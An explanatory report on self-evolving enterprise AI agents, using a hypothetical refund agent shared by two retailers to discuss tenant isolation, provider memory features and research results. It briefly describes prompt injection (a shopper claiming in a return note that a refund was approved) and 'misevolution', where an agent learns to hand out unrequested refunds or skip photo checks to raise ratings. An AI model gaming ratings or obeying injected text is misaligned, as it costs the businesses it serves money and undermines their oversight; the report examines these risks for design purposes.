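# Self-evolving enterprise AI agents and the security of serving many customers on shared systems

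## What a self-evolving agent is, and what it means to share a service

A self-evolving agent is software, built around a language model, that changes in response to its own experience after a company starts using it. The version a company tested one month may therefore differ from the one running the next. Companies use AI agents for routine tasks such as settling refunds, sorting insurance claims and changing hotel bookings. Many rent the agent from a provider whose system serves a large number of customers at once, so the same system may handle the records of competing firms.

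Suppose a provider runs a refund agent for retailer A, which sells clothes, and retailer B, which sells electronics. When a shopper writes to ask for a refund, the agent looks up the order, reads the retailer's refund policy, and then pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. A lets shoppers keep a cheap garment that arrived torn, while B requires a photograph and the return of the item. The agent learns from corrections made by the retailers' support staff and from shoppers' ratings.

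The case is invented, but it resembles one in Hindustan Times' *Next AI advantage will be continuous improvement*, in which a retailer's agent mistakes a damaged-item claim for a change of mind and applies the wrong refund policy. A human colleague corrects the mistake, but the agent repeats it on a near-identical claim weeks later because nothing carried the correction forward. Self-evolution is an attempt to make agents retain such corrections.

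### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. In most deployed systems the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the model by itself keeps no record of earlier cases. It works from its context window, the text available to it as it produces each piece of output. For the refund agent, the window holds the provider's instructions, the shopper's messages, the retailer's policy and any records the surrounding software has fetched.

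A tool call turns the model's output into an action. The surrounding software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the values, or arguments, that it takes. To refund a shopper, the model writes the refund tool's name with an order number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. Memory here means text or records that the agent stores from earlier tasks and retrieves for later ones.

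Such a system differs from fixed software even before it learns anything. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) starts with conventional software, where source code determines which record a program requests. To make it request a different record, an attacker has to change the code or steal a credential, the password or token that proves who is calling. A language model samples the arguments for its calls from a probability distribution shaped by everything in its context window, so identical requests can lead to different calls. Testing also gives weaker assurance than it does for a fixed program, because a long run of correct answers can show that the agent rarely errs, but not that it cannot err.

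Some of the text in the window comes from outsiders. In a prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction. The injection is direct when someone types the text into the conversation, and indirect when the text arrives in material the agent retrieves, such as an email, a support ticket or a supplier's PDF. For example, a dishonest shopper might write in the "reason for return" box that the shop has already approved a full refund. The provider's instructions and the shopper's note reach the model through the same channel, and Baig and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

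### How an agent changes itself

An agent that keeps records does not necessarily evolve. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, reserve the term for an agent that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture on the basis of its own activity or feedback, with the aim of doing better in future. They set three conditions:

- The change must come from the agent's experience.
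- It must persist and alter later behaviour, which rules out merely following an instruction for the moment.
- The agent must have some means of exploring or of starting to learn on its own initiative.

Few systems meet the last condition in full. Gao and colleagues call complete autonomy an aspiration and include weaker forms in their survey.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) distinguishes self-evolving agents from other agents by where updates happen. A stateful agent keeps material from one turn to the next, an adaptive agent revises that material from experience, and a self-evolving agent makes the revisions inside its own running loop. A system that only looks things up in a fixed archive does not meet the definition.

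Businesses use the term more loosely. Hindustan Times distinguishes a governed loop, in which people approve each change before it goes live, from an agent that changes its own behaviour with little human involvement, and notes that vendors sell both as self-improving. Both matter to retailers A and B, so "self-evolving" here means any agent whose model, memory, tools or workflow changes as a result of its own experience after deployment, whether or not a person approves the change.

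The standard formal description is short. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write an agent's changeable parts as

θ = (M, mem, T, W)

where M is the language model, mem the memory, T the tools and W the workflow, meaning the ordered steps, checks and hand-offs of a task. When the agent works on a task it leaves a trajectory τ, the record of the situations it met and the actions it took. It then receives feedback r, from outside or from its own assessment. An update function f turns the old agent into a new one:

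θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The new agent takes the next task, and the function is applied again. After a thousand refunds, the agent depends on its starting state and a thousand trajectories, so two initially identical copies will usually differ if one has served only A and the other only B.

The designer aims to choose f to maximise the sum of a utility u(τ, r) over all tasks, where u normally measures performance. If u is the shopper's rating, any habit that raises ratings looks like progress. Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent whose memory associates refunds with good feedback and which begins to offer refunds that nobody requested. They call this misevolution, meaning self-evolution that leads an agent to undesirable or harmful behaviour nobody intended.

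Chen and colleagues break the function f into steps. The agent first proposes a set of candidate changes. A selection step then picks one, or none, using an estimate of usefulness and a separate condition for authorisation. After that, the system commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the change. This finer description is more useful to a provider because it shows where checks could go. It also separates usefulness from authorisation, which a single score combines. Success in one case is evidence that a change is useful, but it doesn't authorise the system to apply the change more widely.

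### The four components

Wang (2026) writes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that "an agent can get better at its job without a new model." Memory is the plainest example. After A's staff correct it, the refund agent might store the note "a seam torn on arrival is damage, not a change of mind" and retrieve it when the next torn garment comes up. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent working on ServiceNow and ERPNext, two platforms for running company operations, similarly wrote files describing procedures that had worked. The collection grew quickly over the first third of the tasks, then levelled off once most kinds of task had appeared. On GitLab, a code-hosting platform whose interface the model already knew well, the agent wrote to its files only three times.

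A change to the tools gives the agent new code to run. The refund agent could write and save a small program that calculates the amount due after discounts and delivery charges, then run it in later cases. Other agents search public code repositories and adopt what they find. Saved code is more predictable than a model's arithmetic, but a mistake in the code recurs in every case that meets the same conditions.

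Workflow changes alter the order of work or who does it. If the agent finds that cases close faster and ratings rise when it pays before asking for a photograph, it could move the photograph check to the end or drop it. Some systems search for such changes automatically. AFlow, which Shao and colleagues tested, represents a workflow as code, runs variations of it, and uses the results to decide which to explore further.

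The model itself changes when a person or the agent trains its weights further. For example, the provider could train it on conversations that received high ratings. In some research systems, the model also generates its own training problems. Absolute-Zero has one model alternate between setting coding problems and solving them. A provider can also train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one customer or task, and attach it to a shared base model instead of retraining the whole model. With either method, what is learned is spread across the weights, so a reviewer cannot read or delete it as she could a line of memory.

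*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses the same four headings, but the division is a convention. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) mentions a rival scheme with only two classes, the model and the scaffold around it. Lessons also move from one part of a system to another. Chen and colleagues follow one sentence through a system: "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more." On a web page, it is an unverified claim by a stranger. In long-term memory, it is a personal preference. As a workflow rule, it steers many later tasks, and as a template for tool arguments, it can cause the agent to spend money. The wording stays the same, but how long it persists and how widely it applies depend on where the system stores it.

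### Tenants, isolation and entitlement

In software sold as a service, a tenant is a customer organisation that shares the service with others. A and B are tenants, and their shoppers and staff are users. A service is multi-tenant when several tenants share the same software, hardware or model. IBM's *What is multi-tenant?* describes the classic form, in which tenants share one running copy of an application, one database and one set of hardware, but cannot see each other's data.

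Real products combine shared and separate resources. *Re-defining multi-tenancy*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a product with three parts. One shares both computing and storage among all tenants, another shares computing but gives each tenant its own storage, and the third shares storage but gives each tenant its own computing. The term "multi-tenant" therefore doesn't specify which resources customers share. A refund agent has more components that could be shared, since A and B might use the same model with separate memories, or have separate workflows that call the same tools.

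Tenant isolation is the set of controls meant to stop one tenant from reading or affecting another tenant's data. AWS's *Tenant isolation* explains that a user can be authenticated (the system knows who she is) and authorised (her role allows the operation) and still reach another tenant's records, because neither check verifies which tenant a record belongs to. Isolation adds that check to every request. Providers apply it at several layers, from separate databases to filters on a shared table.

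The service checks each request against an entitlement, the set of tenants or records that a user or credential is permitted to reach. Baig and colleagues write it E(p) for a user p. In the usual design, a request names a tenant t, and the service returns t's records if t belongs to E(p). A clerk at retailer A has the entitlement {A}. An outside call centre that handles complaints for retailers A and B may hold {A, B}, and an agent working under its login passes the check whichever of the two it names. Wide entitlements also occurred in the hotel system that Baig and colleagues studied, where most users could reach few properties but operators of hotel portfolios could reach many.

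### How far a change travels

A learned change has a scope as well as a location. In *Who Remembers What?*, Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) sort each lesson by whether it is specific to a user and whether it is specific to an agent. The four possible scopes are one user with one agent, one user with any agent, any user with one agent, and any user with any agent. The scheme has no level for a customer organisation, which in a commercial service sits between the single user and all users. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) comes closer, with separate memory spaces for users, teams and projects.

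Providers have a reason to want the wider scopes. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, memory private to each user-agent pair raised the task completion rate by about 4 percentage points over no memory, and memory with all four scopes raised it by up to 16. The users were synthetic and the tasks were mostly programming and spreadsheets, so the size of the gain may not carry over to refunds. Some gain is still plausible, because two retailers see more unusual cases than one.

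The table below crosses the four components with three scopes for the refund agent.

| Component | One user | One tenant (A) | All tenants (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stored: an adapter trained on one clerk's corrections. Affected: that clerk and the shoppers whose cases she handles. | Stored: an adapter trained on A's conversations. Affected: all of A's shoppers and staff. | Stored: new weights for the shared model, trained on conversations from A and B. Affected: everyone; traces of A's conversations could surface in answers to B. |
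| Memory | Stored: a note that one shopper prefers store credit. Affected: that shopper. | Stored: "a torn seam is damage". Affected: every shopper who returns clothes to A. | Stored: "ask for the order number first". Affected: shoppers at both retailers; any detail of A's business left in the note becomes readable in B's cases. |
| Tools | Stored: a script that lists one clerk's open cases. Affected: that clerk. | Stored: a calculator for A's discounts and charges. Affected: A's shoppers and A's accounts. | Stored: a program that reads a courier's tracking page. Affected: both retailers, if the program has a fault or sends data elsewhere. |
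| Workflow | Stored: a rule that sends one shopper's claims to a human. Affected: that shopper and the staff who take the claims. | Stored: A's sequence of steps, with no photograph for cheap items. Affected: A's shoppers, and A's losses to false claims. | Stored: one sequence for everybody, with no photograph for cheap items. Affected: both retailers, including B, whose policy requires the photograph. |

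The last cell contains none of A's data, so nobody at B could learn anything about A's customers or finances from it, and even perfect isolation between databases would not block it. But B would still pay claims that its own policy rejects.

Whether A's data can reach B is therefore one question, and whether the agent still behaves acceptably for A (or for B) is another. Wang and colleagues build a similar separation into their memory system. Each entry e has a generalisation scope G(e), the users and agents for whom the lesson holds, and a disclosure boundary D(e), the users and agents it may reach without exposing the person it came from. The permitted audience must lie inside both:

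Aud(e) ⊆ G(e) ∩ D(e)

A lesson can meet one condition and fail the other. "Shoppers may keep cheap torn garments" is A's published policy, so B may see it, but it is wrong for B. A note that a certain courier loses parcels from A's northern warehouse may be useful and correct for B, but A would not want B to have it. The ShareMem system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) handles part of the problem by pooling experience across users while leaving each user's preferences with that user. This works only as well as the system sorts what to share from what to keep private, since a lesson about procedure can contain a private fact.

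The two questions also call for different evidence. An investigator can find out whether A's data can reach B by tracing the tables, memories, and weights they share, and the credentials that cover both. Checking whether the agent behaves acceptably for A requires comparing its decisions with A's policy, and repeating the comparison as θ changes. This check is needed even if the agent serves only A, on A's own hardware, because it can still learn to hand out refunds to get good ratings.

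## What providers say their agents learn and how they keep customers apart

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell services on which a company could build the refund agent, and their manuals, announcements and security papers describe what an agent may store and who can access that data. These documents are good evidence of how a provider designed its product and what it has promised, but much weaker evidence that the product works, because the provider wrote them and they seldom contain a test that an outsider could repeat.

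### What changes with use

Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, can automatically turn finished conversations into lessons. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* describes three steps. Extraction goes through a conversation turn by turn and checks whether the task, which AWS calls an episode, is complete. Consolidation writes a single record of the episode, with the situation, the user's aim, an assessment of the result and the reasons for it. Reflection then compares many episodes in the background to find combinations of tools that tend to succeed and failures that recur. For the refund agent, an episode might record one torn seam and the clerk's correction, and a reflection might state the rule that several such cases share.

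Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) introduces "procedural memory" for Foundry Agent Service, the company's counterpart to AgentCore. The service examines records of past tasks for successful patterns, wasteful routes and missing steps. From these it extracts procedures that specify when they apply and what to do, including the order of actions and the required checks. When a similar task arrives, the service puts the relevant procedure into the model's context. These procedures act as workflows but are stored in memory, so a company that reviewed only changes to its workflow code would miss them. Microsoft reports an improvement of about 5% on two benchmarks, one of which it wrote. Despite the announcement's title, Microsoft's documentation still describes the memory feature as a preview.

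Anthropic's Managed Agents write to memory stores as they work, and over many sessions the stores accumulate duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a "dream" as a job that takes one existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, and writes a new store. The job merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. Developers can steer it towards a theme, but a request to change one sentence generally has no effect, because the model rewrites the store as a whole. Preferring the latest value works well for a shopper's new address but less well for refund rules, since a clerk's recent mistake could replace an older, correct entry.

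Google's equivalent, Memory Bank, keeps generated memories under the identity of a particular user or other party, records revisions, and can delete entries automatically after a set time, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*. An agent on Google's own runtime needs no further permission to read, write and generate memories, according to Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank*. OpenAI sells workspace agents, which the staff of one company build and share inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) claims that they "get better as teams use them" because they have memory and people can correct them in conversation.

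AWS also sells *AgentCore optimization*, a feature that drafts new instructions for an agent. The developer supplies traces (records of what the agent did on real tasks) and chooses an evaluator, the measure to improve. The service analyses the failures and proposes new wording for the tool descriptions and the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context window. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026) justifies the feature by citing failures that raise no error and are noticed only when customers complain weeks later. To find them, the service groups failures, requests and sequences of steps across hundreds of sessions.

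In terms of θ = (M, mem, T, W), these features change the memory (mem), the descriptions of the tools (T) and, through stored procedures, the workflow (W). They don't change the model (M), so what the agent learns stays in text that a person can inspect.

### Who approves a change

Writing in Hindustan Times, Mukesh Bansal, founder of the AI vendor NuPlay AI, describes a governed loop: experience, feedback, evaluation, diagnosis, change, testing and deployment, which produces new experience. He argues that a person should validate every change before it goes live, particularly in claims, underwriting and credit. The large providers follow that rule for some changes and leave others to the software.

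| Feature | What changes | Where the change sits | Who approves it | Whose experience contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS episodic memory | Episodes and reflections | Namespaces (labelled sections) of a memory resource | The service writes records automatically; AWS describes no prior approval | One user, or every user of the resource |
| AWS optimization | System prompt and tool descriptions | A new version of the agent's configuration | The developer, with tests available beforehand | Users in the traces that the developer supplies |
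| Microsoft procedural memory | Procedures for recurring tasks | A managed memory store | Microsoft describes no prior approval; developers can edit or delete items | Users in the tasks that the service examines |
| Google Memory Bank | Generated memories | The bank, under one identity's scope | The agent's runtime has permission to write by default | The identity in that scope |
| OpenAI workspace agents | Memory, instructions and tools | Memory for each user or Slack channel; saved versions of the agent | The builder saves changes to instructions; OpenAI describes no prior approval for memory | One user, or everyone in a channel |
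| Anthropic dreams | A reorganised memory store | A separate new store | The developer, or nobody if the developer chooses automatic updates | The sessions that the developer selects |

When a developer manages an agent's settings in a versioned bundle, AWS writes the improved configuration to a new version and keeps the old one. AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Adds Three New Layers of Agent Knowledge* (2026) describes two tests that can follow. A batch evaluation runs the new version against a fixed set of cases, and an A/B test divides live traffic between the old and new versions. The A/B test gives more realistic evidence, but it exposes some real shoppers to an unproven version. Both tests are also subject to any flaws in the chosen evaluator, such as a reliance on shoppers' ratings.

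Anthropic's dreaming feature never modifies the input memory store, so a developer can discard the result after comparing it with the original. But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a choice between letting dreaming update memory automatically and having a person review the changes first. Companies using the same feature can therefore differ in whether their agents change themselves without human review.

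Providers seldom use the word "self-evolving". Microsoft and Anthropic write about "self-improving agents", and AWS about continuous improvement. In current products, these labels usually mean that people decide on changes to prompts, tools and configuration, while the software writes memory by itself. Microsoft similarly defines a self-improving agent as a combination of tuning at design time and learning from live tasks. An agent whose label suggests autonomy may therefore improve mostly through a developer choosing between drafts, and a product with a careful approval process for prompts may have none for memory.

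The gap matters because the same instruction could be added to the system prompt or stored as a procedure. Adding "Pay first and ask for the photograph afterwards" to the system prompt would require a new version and perhaps a test, but as a stored procedure it could take effect the next time the agent retrieved it.

Approving an agent's action is also easy to confuse with approving what it has learned. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says that, by default, an agent asks a person before it changes something in a connected app, such as by sending a message or deleting a file, though a builder can set these actions to "Never ask". A clerk who approves a refund this way may not know that the agent proposed it because of a memory from last month.

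### Whose data improves whose service

The rules on using one customer's data to improve the service for another depend on who counts as the customer. If a software firm builds the refund agent on AgentCore, AWS's customer is the firm. Retailers A and B are the firm's customers, and AWS need not know that they exist. AWS's promises to keep its customers apart therefore protect the firm from other firms. The firm is responsible for separating A from B, using settings that AWS provides.

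The most direct statement about model training comes from OpenAI, whose *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) commits it to not training on business data by default. Customer A's conversations should therefore not enter the weights that serve customer B unless A agrees otherwise. The agent keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in the messaging service Slack, with no cross-reference between the two. A channel's memory still combines what the agent learns from everyone who uses it there.

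On AgentCore, the developer's configuration determines whether reflections combine data from different customers. Every episode comes from a single session, but the developer may store reflections at a broader level than the episodes behind them. The usual namespaces have levels for the memory strategy, the actor (here, the user) and the session, but none for the customer organisation. If the firm keeps episodes from A's and B's shoppers in one memory resource and reflects at the strategy level, the reflections draw on both. AWS warns that reflections can span several actors, and advises developers to consider the privacy implications and to add filters or reflect on each actor separately. Reflecting on each actor separately would protect B, but it would stop A's agent from learning from A's own shoppers as a group. A separate memory resource for each retailer would protect B and still allow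 that learning.

The firm faces a similar decision with Anthropic's dreams. The developer passes a list of session identifiers, and *Dreams* contains no requirement that they belong to the same end customer. A single job run on both retailers' transcripts would put lessons from both in one store. i-SCOOP, a business technology site, describes a safer arrangement for the same product, in which many sessions share a read-only store of general standards and each user or team has a separate store for its own experience.

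EY's *Is India ready for Agentic AI?* presents pooling as one of the main attractions of agents. EY writes that when someone corrects one copy of an agent through further training or a new prompt, every other copy learns from the correction instantly. That is true of copies that share the same weights or prompt. EY does not specify whether the copies may work for different companies, which A and B would want to know.

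### The layers of isolation

Providers separate customers at several points between the user's request and the stored data. An agent that writes and runs its own code needs a sandbox, which limits what the code can access. One kind of sandbox is a container, a group of programs that the operating system restricts to their own files and resources. All the containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code in one container reach another. Another kind is a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who takes control of that kernel must still break through the software that divides the physical machine. A microVM takes somewhat more memory and start-up time than a container.

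AgentCore runs each user session in its own microVM, with a separate processor allocation, memory and file system, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. Files can outlast a pause in the session. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) describes storage of up to 1 GB per session, which is kept for 14 idle days and which other sessions cannot access. These measures should stop code in one customer's session from reading the working files in another's. They do not protect long-term memory, which must be stored outside the microVM to survive the session. If both sessions query the same memory resource, running them in separate microVMs does not affect what the queries return.

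Network rules limit which other machines an agent can contact. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, Browser, and Code Interpreter add support for VPC* (2025) describes a way for a company to connect its agents to a virtual private cloud, a private section of Amazon's network. A company could use this to block an agent from sending A's order list to an unknown internet address. But the refund agent needs to reach the order system and usually an email service, and a rule that lets it email A's shopper doesn't stop it from including B's data in the email.

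#### Identity and permission

The service issues an identity token at login and uses it to check that each caller is entitled to what they request. In Microsoft's product, the developer can set the memory's scope to the current user. Microsoft says the service first looks for that user in a header, a labelled field in the web request. If the header is absent, it takes the organisation's and the user's identifiers from the login token. The header is for firms whose own server makes requests on behalf of end users, as the refund firm's would. In that case, Microsoft's service separates memories by the identifier it receives, so the firm's server must send the right one. If a bug sent one shopper's identifier with another's request, the service would open the wrong memory.

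An agent's access also depends on the account behind each tool. OpenAI lets the agent's builder choose between end-user accounts and an agent-owned account. With end-user accounts, each person logs in to the connected app, so the app applies that person's permissions. With an agent-owned account, everyone who runs the agent uses the same login. Slack allows only agent-owned accounts, because it cannot pause a run while each person logs in. Everyone in the channel may then reach whatever the agent's account can reach. OpenAI recommends using a dedicated account with minimal access rather than an employee's own.

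OpenAI also lets builders restrict the requests an agent sends to an app, for example by allowing email only to one domain. The restriction does not filter what the app returns. In OpenAI's example, a builder blocks searches for the word "confidential", but a permitted search still returns an email containing the word.

AWS places a further check at a gateway between the agent and its tools. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a policy that determines which actions the agent may take, and filters that inspect content for prompt injection and sensitive information. Both run outside the agent's own code, which is useful for an agent that changes with use because a new prompt or newly learned procedure doesn't alter the gateway. However, the content filters solve a different problem from tenant isolation. An order number from customer B may not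 look sensitive, and showing it is a leak only because the reader works for customer A.

#### Databases and search

Separate databases give the simplest guarantee, because A's database doesn't contain B's rows and so a query to it cannot return them. The system could still connect to the wrong database, and an administrator's credentials might open both. A shared table holds both retailers' rows, each marked with its owner, and a row filter adds the condition "owner is A" to every query made for A. This is cheaper and easier to maintain, but it depends on the filter applying to every route into the table, including reports, exports and maintenance scripts.

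In August, Microsoft (2026) published a worked example of the shared design for agent memory. A user, Theo, tells the agent that his favourite colour is vermilion, and the agent remembers it when he asks in a new conversation. A second user, Casey, asks the same question of an agent with the same database and gets none of Theo's information, because the database stores and searches the data for each user identifier in a separate section, called a partition. The example shows how the design should behave when both users are honest and their identifiers are correct, but it does not test what happens if Casey tries to impersonate Theo.

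According to Google Cloud's *Fetch memories*, retrieving memories by scope from Google's memory service returns only those whose scope exactly matches the request, so a request for one user's memories cannot pick up another's by a partial match. A separate command, which developers need for maintenance, lists every memory in the bank. If they also gave the refund agent a tool that called this command, the agent could read every memory despite the exact matching in scoped retrieval.

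Agents usually search memory by meaning. The software converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A vector index then finds the entries nearest to a question, regardless of which tenant owns them. The closest match for A's torn seam may be B's note about a torn laptop sleeve, so a shared index also needs a filter on the tenant. The filter should apply during the search. If the software takes the ten nearest entries and only then removes B's, A may be left with two results even though its own memory held twenty. Separate indexes avoid this but require managing one for each retailer.

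Google limits the similarity search itself to one identity. AWS relies on namespaces. *Organizing Agents’ memory at scale*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, treats namespace design as a security decision because namespaces determine both who can access a record and how the agent finds it.

#### Keys, models and logs

Encryption protects stored data from someone who obtains the files without the key. By default, AWS manages the key for an agent's memory. AWS publishes a compliance check that fails unless the memory uses a key the customer controls, and it rates the issue as medium severity. A company that controls its key can decide who may use it and when to withdraw it. But "customer" again means the firm that built the agent. If retailers A and B share a memory resource with one key, that key decrypts both sets of records. To give each retailer its own key, the firm would need to create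 separate resources or encrypt the records itself before storing them. Encryption in storage does not protect against a badly scoped request, because the service decrypts any records that its access rules allow the caller to read.

Model serving is the layer that tenants most often share, because a large model needs expensive processors and one copy can answer many customers in turn. The provider keeps each customer's context window separate, but all customers share the weights, the hardware and sometimes caches of earlier work, which can create a side channel.

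The choice of model can also change which company holds the data. Securosis, a security research firm, criticised Amazon over the launch of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on its Bedrock service in June 2026. It quoted an AWS notice that data leaves Amazon's security boundary once a customer opts into data retention for these models. Securosis had regarded Bedrock's separation from the model makers as the main reason to use it. A retailer that had checked only AWS's controls would now have to check a second company's as well, although retaining data is not the same as training on it.

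Logs let a company reconstruct what an agent did and when it learned to do it. OpenAI records each time a workspace agent reads, writes or deletes a memory, along with its messages and its calls to connected apps. Customers can export these records as files that nobody can alter, and OpenAI aims for 99% of events to appear in under 30 minutes. An administrator could use the records to find the day the refund agent first stored a bad rule.

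The same logs hold another copy of the customer's business information. Anthropic keeps session transcripts, including the transcript of a dream, until the developer deletes them, and it excludes Managed Agents from its zero-retention terms unless the customer hosts the agents itself. Deleting a lesson from memory can therefore leave behind the conversation that produced it. Agents can also learn from logs. If the refund firm keeps traces from A and B together and uses AWS's service to improve the prompt, a lesson from A's cases can reach B through the prompt even when their memories are completely separate.

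### What separation costs

A dedicated design gives each tenant its own computing, storage or agent, while a pooled design shares them and relies on filters. The difference in computing cost comes mainly from idle machines. Let dᵢ(t) be the number of machines that tenant i needs at time t. The provider must then buy

dedicated capacity = Σᵢ maxₜ dᵢ(t)

pooled capacity = maxₜ Σᵢ dᵢ(t)

The dedicated figure is the sum of each tenant's peak demand, and the pooled figure is the peak of their combined demand, which can never exceed that sum. Suppose A needs 10 machines in the morning and 2 in the evening, and B needs the reverse. Dedicated computing takes 20 machines and pooled computing takes 12. In the week after Christmas, both retailers may need 10 machines at once because shoppers return gifts to them at the same hours. A provider that must cover that week saves no machines by pooling.

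AWS sells a dedicated option, "Instances", which runs agents on machines in the customer's own account. In its *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS recommends this option for long-running agents and those that need dedicated computing resources. Here too, the account belongs to the refund firm, so the firm would have to assign separate instances or accounts to retailers A and B to keep them apart at this level.

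Anthropic charges for dreams by the amount of text processed, and the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. Two jobs over 50 sessions each should therefore cost about as much as one job over 100, apart from the cost of reading each memory store. But separating what agents learn means A and B lose the benefit of each other's experience, so pooling remains attractive even where storage is cheap.

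Separate learning also makes more work for the firm. Serving 500 retailers requires 500 memory stores, and perhaps as many keys and version histories. Anthropic caps the number of stores an organisation may hold, and a dream can fail because its working storage would exceed the cap. Reviewers would have to read 500 different sets of proposed changes, whereas with shared learning they could read each change once for everybody. A firm without the staff to do this will be tempted to switch on automatic updates, so the design that best protects A's data may leave A's agent with less supervision.

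### How many companies use agents

Surveys suggest that agents are common in large companies, though the figures depend heavily on how respondents understood the question. Bansal's article draws on an EY survey, which found that 47% of Indian organisations had several uses of generative AI in operation and 24% were deploying agentic AI. EY (2025) published the results with the Confederation of Indian Industry in November 2025, and EY's *Agentic AI report 2026* dates the survey to the same year. According to Asia Insurance Post, senior executives answered for 200 organisations in more than 20 industries, and the sample included government bodies, start-ups and the Indian arms of multinationals. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 24% figure, and nothing in EY's account indicates that the sample was random.

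The 24% comes from the question "What best describes the maturity of AI deployment in your organization?" Respondents could choose simple assistants, automated workflows, systems that handle several media, or autonomous agents that use tools and make decisions. A company with a few agents and many assistants might have chosen either answer. In the same survey, only 13% said their organisation distinguished very clearly between traditional, generative and agentic AI. EY takes this as a sign that the technologies are converging, but it also casts doubt on the 24%, since many respondents may have understood the terms differently.

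The report presents some of its other numbers carelessly. Its executive summary says that nearly half of respondents had moved over 21% of their pilot projects into production. Its chart shows that only 19% had moved more than 20%, while nearly half had moved more than 10%.

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more recent survey by McKinsey, which collected answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June and weighted them by each country's share of world output. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The shares for any single function were much lower. The highest were in IT, knowledge management and software engineering,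 where between 10% and 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

Both consultancies sell advice on adopting AI, and both rely on employees' descriptions of their own organisations. McKinsey at least defined agents, as systems built on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. That definition covers agents whose memory and instructions haven't changed since launch as well as agents that rewrite their own procedures. EY's wording doesn't separate the two either, so the figures give only an upper limit on the use of self-evolving agents among the respondents' organisations, and the true number could be anywhere below it.

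## Experiments on whether agents improve with experience

Researchers test whether an agent improves with use by giving the same tasks to an agent that learns and to one that doesn't, then comparing their scores. In 2026 most of these experiments used benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and the learning agents usually did better. LinkedIn and the Chinese delivery company Meituan have also published results from their own customer service. These results are closer to the refund agent's work but harder to interpret.

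### How experience becomes better performance

In the simplest method, which the providers' memory features use, a language model turns the record of a finished task into lessons for later ones. *FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) prompts the model to write three to five rules, each with a situation, an action and a reason, and to leave out the names of particular objects and places so that the rules apply to other cases.

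*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) used a model to diagnose a customer-service agent's failed conversations. In 56% of them, the guidance the agent needed was missing, unclear or in a document it never loaded. In the other 44%, the agent had read clear guidance but not followed it, which better guidance would not fix. The paper's system therefore writes rules first and then trains an adapter to make the agent follow them.

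Tools need pruning as well as creating, because every tool's description takes up space in the context window. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* found that one model's accuracy fell to 34.5% as its list of tools grew from 30 to 240, while a pruned list kept it at 53.8% or above. The pruning method, LOTS, gives each tool s a score for each request x:

I(s) = L(y | h) − L(y | h without s)

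Here y is the agent's answer, h is the recorded context, and L is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of y. To score a tool, the software removes the tool's output, keeps the answer fixed, and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It averages the scores over all requests of the same kind and offers only the highest-scoring tools for later requests. If the refund agent's decisions become much less likely without the order lookup, the software keeps the lookup. The score measures how much the model relies on a tool, so a lookup that returns outdated prices could also score well.

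Another approach generates many versions of an agent's instructions or workflow and keeps those that score best. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, do this with a genetic algorithm. A language model writes a population of system prompts from the company's business rules. The software scores each prompt on a set of test cases and gives zero to any that breaks a business rule. It keeps the best prompts, then combines pairs of them and alters the results to refill the population for the next round. In a trial with 30 test cases, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3% in two rounds, a gain of two cases.

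A score alone doesn't show why a version failed, so this kind of search needs many runs. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full record of each attempt to a second agent, the optimiser, which looks for the cause of any failure and proposes a change to the prompt, workflow, tools or memory. For example, records showed that a programming agent often committed its changes too early and so submitted an empty patch. Adding one check before submission raised its pass rate by over 2%. The optimiser collects proposals from a batch of four tasks and merges them into changes that should suit the whole domain. Without the merging step, scores on three groups of tasks fell by 1.8 to 3.1 points, because the changes fitted individual tasks too closely.

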